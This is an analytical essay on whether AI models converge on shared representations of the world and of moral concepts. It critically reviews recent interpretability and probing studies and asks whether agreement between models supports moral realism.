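Models might give similar answers because they represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

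The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, the researchers listed the ten pictures that an image model represented most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common, counting a picture and its caption as the same entry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with larger collections. With 1,024 pictures, an image model and a language model scored 0.135, against 0.01 by chance, which means they shared one or two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pictures, the score was 0.008. It held steady only when the lists of neighbours grew along with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two models agree on broad categories but not on finer structure. Both may recognise a car, for example, but one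 groups cars by pose and the other by make. They also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to image models as the language models improved.

In the larger collections, pairs of models that used the same kind of data stayed similar. This is limited evidence that the subject itself produces agreement, because two language models may have learned from the same text. Comparing text models with image models largely avoids that problem, but the evidence from that comparison now looks weaker.

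### Untrained networks and shared words

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with untrained versions of the same networks, which had random parameters. They used CKA, the measure of internal similarity described in the last section. The trained models had an average similarity of 0.612 and the untrained ones 0.864. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high CKA score can't show that two networks have learned to represent the same reality.

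Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less similar. The second conclusion is less certain, because even a random network tends to give similar representations to questions with similar wording and layout. Two random networks could therefore score high on similarity because of wording alone, while two trained networks could score lower even though they represent meaning more similarly.

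Usama and Chang also found that internal similarity between models predicted matching answers poorly. It averaged 0.951 on questions where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. On questions about science and misconceptions, models were more alike internally on hard problems than on easy ones. School mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

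That would support the truth explanation for mathematics, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Some accuracy scores are also odd. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters got 51% of the questions right, while one with 1.5 billion got 55%. The test may have recorded some answers incorrectly, which would affect the division into easy and hard problems.

The best recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then compared how 23 language models from five families arranged 1,456 words. In the late layers, the average similarity between families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. The vectors that the models use to choose output words already had a similarity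 of 0.64 before the researchers accounted for the layers between the measured activity and the output.

The arrangements were so alike that a single rotation, fitted on some words, could map other words from one model to another. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a Llama model trained only on text and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which also handles images. When they added it to Qwen's representation of a dog photo, Qwen answered "elephant". Rotations also worked with image classifiers never trained on text.

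Shared text can't explain that last result, though people chose the categories the classifiers learned. The result also concerns visible things. A photo shows an elephant much more directly than it shows disloyalty, so convergence on objects is weak evidence about convergence on morals.

An experiment with artificial languages shows that networks can become similar without shared text. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, built pairs of languages with different words and low-level rules but the same high-level rules, much as translations use different words for the same meaning. They trained a separate network on each language. The networks' middle layers represented a sentence and its translation similarly, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels of rules. Two cultures' moral writings could likewise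 produce similar models if human life gave those writings the same underlying structure.

Even strong similarity wouldn't show what the representations are about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog or horse in poor light" and is always right. The same ambiguity would apply to two models with the same internal structure. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger networks offer more chances for accidental similarity. Correcting for this removed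 many of the reported effects, although some local similarities remained.

### Moral concepts inside models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the internal activity of 14 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, half of them base models. They averaged each model's activity over scenarios about one moral foundation, such as loyalty, and subtracted its average over other scenarios. The result is a direction that represents that foundation in the model.

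These directions separated Reddit posts consistently with human labels of the posts' moral content. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral answers predictably, so the model uses these representations when it answers. The structure arose in pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. This suggests that models from several developers learn similar moral concepts from text before anyone rewards them for particular verdicts.

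People can share a moral concept and still reach different judgments, as when two people both understand loyalty but disagree about whether an employee should report a dishonest colleague. Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the theory that human morality has several distinct foundations. But the directions could equally reflect how people write about morality in the text the models learned from.

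Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations on three base models from the Allen Institute for AI. The probes' directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. They didn't form the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts, one concerned with individuals and the other with group loyalty and order. But the test couldn't have confirmed those groups, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

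Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, and concludes that the models represent a moral tension rather than a settled verdict. The probes can't establish this, because they were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, which doesn't require detecting a verdict even if the model has one. A better test would train a probe to predict which side a model will take, then check whether the same probe works on a model from another family.

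### From agreement to moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Agreement between models might seem to support it:

1. Models from separate developers give the same answers to many moral questions.
2. If there were no moral truths, they would be unlikely to agree so much.
3. Their agreement is therefore evidence of moral truths.

Philosophers of science make a similar argument, called convergent realism, that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren note that Huh and colleagues linked their hypothesis to this view.

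The usual reply rejects the second step, since models that learned from the same human writing would agree whether or not it contained moral truths. Suppose the models had a 95% chance of agreeing if realism were true and a 90% chance if it were false. Someone who began with even odds on realism should then raise their confidence only to 51%. If the models had learned from unrelated traditions, their chance of agreeing if realism were false might be only 30%, and the same agreement would justify raising confidence to 76%. The argument therefore depends much more on how independent the models are than on how often they agree.

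One finding seems to weaken this reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched training data for text that matched models' moral reasoning in different languages. The matching text was mostly in the same language as the reasoning and often local in origin, yet the reasoning had a similar structure across languages. The paper concludes that shared moral reasoning doesn't require shared training evidence. But a multilingual model learns from all its languages together, so it can apply what it learned in English when it reasons in another language. Comparing separate models, each trained on only one language, would be a fairer test.

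In a small experiment posted online, an author with no institutional affiliation tried to get around human consensus by using a fictional case. The author asked five open models whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour, and required them to reason from first principles without appealing to any existing consensus. The author predicted that more capable models would more often reject the plan for the aliens' sake. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 10 of 20 trials, Llama 3.3 70B in 11, Llama 4 Scout in 14 and Qwen3 32B in 16. GPT-OSS 120B, which the author ranked as the most capable, refused to answer in all 20.

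The results are inconclusive, as the author says. The difference between 10 and 16 out of 20 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.10), and one person classified all the answers. The aliens were fictional, but the plan was slavery, which modern text overwhelmingly condemns. The models' post-training could also have taught them the same answer.

A better test would use a practice that the training text mostly defends. Researchers could train several base models on separate bodies of old writing, have them reason at length about the practice, and see whether their views change. The consensus explanation predicts that the models will keep defending it, or at least that they won't all change in the same way. If they all came to condemn it for similar reasons, shared text would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

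Even that wouldn't prove realism. Any group that lives together has reasons to forbid theft and encourage honesty, whatever its members ultimately want. Models could work out such rules from descriptions of human life and still have discovered only what makes cooperation possible. Some realists would answer that moral truth consists of such rules, and no experiment on models could settle that dispute.

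Disagreement between models wouldn't refute realism either. All the problems on AIME 2025 have correct answers, but two of Liu's models gave the same answer to only 37% of them.
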